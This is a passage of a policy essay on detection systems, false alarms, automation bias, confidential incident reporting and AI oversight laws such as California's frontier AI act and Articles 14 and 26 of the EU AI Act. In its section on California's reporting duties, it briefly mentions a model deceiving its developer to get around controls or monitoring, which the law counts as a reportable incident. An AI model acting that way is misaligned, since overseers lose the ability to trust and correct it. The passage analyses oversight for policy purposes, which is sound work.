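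People miss far more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did. Wolfe's group later improved detection with short bursts of practice in which targets were common, but false alarms also increased. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people falsely told they were doing badly raised more false alarms, but their sensitivity did not change.

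These results suggest that such methods mainly lower the screener's threshold for flagging a bag. An institution worried about missed threats may want that, but it also means more bag searches for passengers.

Test threats also show how often staff miss threats, which ordinary records rarely reveal. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A count of the weapons that screeners found could not have shown this. Staff who catch all of 100 test threats could still have a true miss rate of about 3 per cent, because the sample is small. Attackers may also choose items that are harder to recognise than the test images.

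Managers must also keep a test from reaching people it isn't meant for, which NORAD failed to do in November 1979. A school that inserted pictures of guns into its camera system would need to make sure that none could reach the police.

### A human judgement before the machine's

In experiments on automation bias, people were much less likely to catch a threat after a machine had cleared it. One remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

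In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

It also removes much of the labour saving, because someone has to examine every case. If the institution acts whenever either the person or the machine flags a threat, it will have more false alarms, because unaided people raise many themselves, as Bono's analysts did.

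Human judgement can also fail. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's Patriot system with the Navy's AEGIS, which is organised to favour the human over the machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

A cheaper option is to have people judge a random sample of the cleared cases without seeing the system's verdict. This would catch few of the missed threats, but if threats are common enough, it would let the institution estimate how many the system misses.

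### Confidential reporting and limited immunity

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA's staff remove the names before they share a report. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, as the programme is called, now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

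Reporting can also protect pilots from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it but waives the penalty for someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have had another in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. Reporting can therefore remove a cost from the formula for the operator's private threshold, where it normally adds one.

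The FAA waives some penalties under this arrangement, and investigators can't go back to a reporter whose name NASA has deleted. The number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens, because people choose what to report. An increase in reports can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people trust the system more.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in its first year, according to Naviair, the country's air traffic control company. Controllers can hardly have made 60 times as many mistakes, so most of the increase must have come from events they would previously have kept to themselves. The law also made it an offence to disclose the reports, so the public can't read them.

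Some staff don't report an event because they don't recognise it as worth reporting, which is a common problem in US hospitals. In addition to immunity, they need examples of what to report and a reply that tells them what happened to their report.

### Reporting duties for AI developers

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

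The definition covers few events. One example is death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. Another is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account would probably fall outside the definition.

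The act also prohibits retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. The updates could prevent a repeat of what happened at Metro, where the second crew assumed that somebody else was dealing with the faulty circuit.

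In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. Article 73 of the EU AI Act normally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws mostly apply after serious harm or a breach of the rules, so staff usually wouldn't have to report a disabled alarm or a near miss that hurt nobody. Whistleblower protection reduces the risk to people who expose their employer, but neither law gives staff the immunity for honest mistakes that American pilots have.

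A wider reporting duty backed by fines could lead developers to file unnecessary reports to protect themselves, as banks do. An independent body with no power to punish could collect reports of minor anomalies, so that the legal duty covers only serious incidents.

### Article 14 and the human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

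These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

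Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on human overseers. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies require, and that naming an overseer can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto that person. Vicente and Matute's experiments support his claim that people generally can't do the job, since a warning only partly protected participants against a biased AI.

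A defender of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a named overseer, since overseers must have both the ability and the authority to override the system. Human review can also work, as it did when Baltimore County's safety office cancelled the Kenwood alert.

The reply shows that human oversight can be useful, but an institution still has to demonstrate that its own overseers are effective. Green proposes that agencies provide evidence of this before they adopt an algorithm. An institution could gather that evidence by inserting known errors into an overseer's work. If it inserted 200 and the overseer caught 60, the catch rate for such errors would be about 30 per cent. Article 14 sets no minimum, so regulators would still have to decide whether that was enough. Testing would take staff time, and an institution might have to give up a system it had already paid for.

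### Publishing thresholds, alarms and outcomes

Protected reports have to stay confidential, but totals can be public. With the right totals, outsiders could check many of an institution's claims:

| Published information | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The threshold, as a probability | How much worse the institution treats a miss than a false alarm |
| Cases examined, and alarms at each stage of review | How much work the alarms create and how many each stage removes |
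| What investigators found after each alarm | Predictive value |
| Results of inserted tests and of blind reviews of cleared cases | How many threats the system and its staff miss |
| Hours when a detector was broken or switched off | How long silence meant nothing |

False-alarm rates need a clear unit because the same alarm can have different rates when counted over different lengths of time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) describes an alarm that predicts when drivers will take over from their car's automation. At one setting, it gave a false alarm in 5.3 per cent of short intervals but in 10 per cent of the longer windows made up of those intervals. Neither figure shows how many false alarms a driver should expect per hour.

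*Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* reports more useful figures for a sensor that detects patients getting out of bed. With a threshold of 0.70, it caught 87 per cent of exits and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. At 0.20, it caught 94.1 per cent and gave 4 false alarms an hour. If a patient gets up once every ten hours, the lower threshold adds about 460 false alarms for each additional exit it catches. With these figures, a hospital can decide whether the lower threshold is worthwhile, and a patient's family can question the decision.

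Institutions should publish a warning system's total alarm rate and the rate for each type of alarm. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a system that warned clinicians about nine symptoms. The system warned about each symptom before 10 per cent of treatments, but it gave at least one warning before 35.7 per cent. When the researchers capped the total at 10 per cent by applying the same risk threshold to every symptom, the system never warned about nausea or anxiety, which readers could not have learned from the total alone.

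An outsider could also work out from the thresholds how the cap changed the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. The threshold for nausea was originally a 22.9 per cent risk, which implies that a miss is about 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The cap raised the threshold to 41 per cent, which reduces the ratio to about 1.4. If the hospital had publicly said that a missed symptom was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the published threshold would contradict that statement.

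Publishing false alarm figures takes work, because someone has to follow up each alarm and record what it was. Managers who know that the public will judge them on false alarms may switch detectors off or stop counting doubtful cases. Small totals can identify individuals, and an exact threshold could help an attacker stay below it. An institution could give the threshold to an independent auditor and publish the rest. Institutions could publish some figures without helping anyone hide a gun or a planned shooting. For example, OpenAI could report its 200 referrals together with the number of flagged accounts its reviewers examined, and a school district could report how many alerts its safety office cancelled and how many still led to a police visit.
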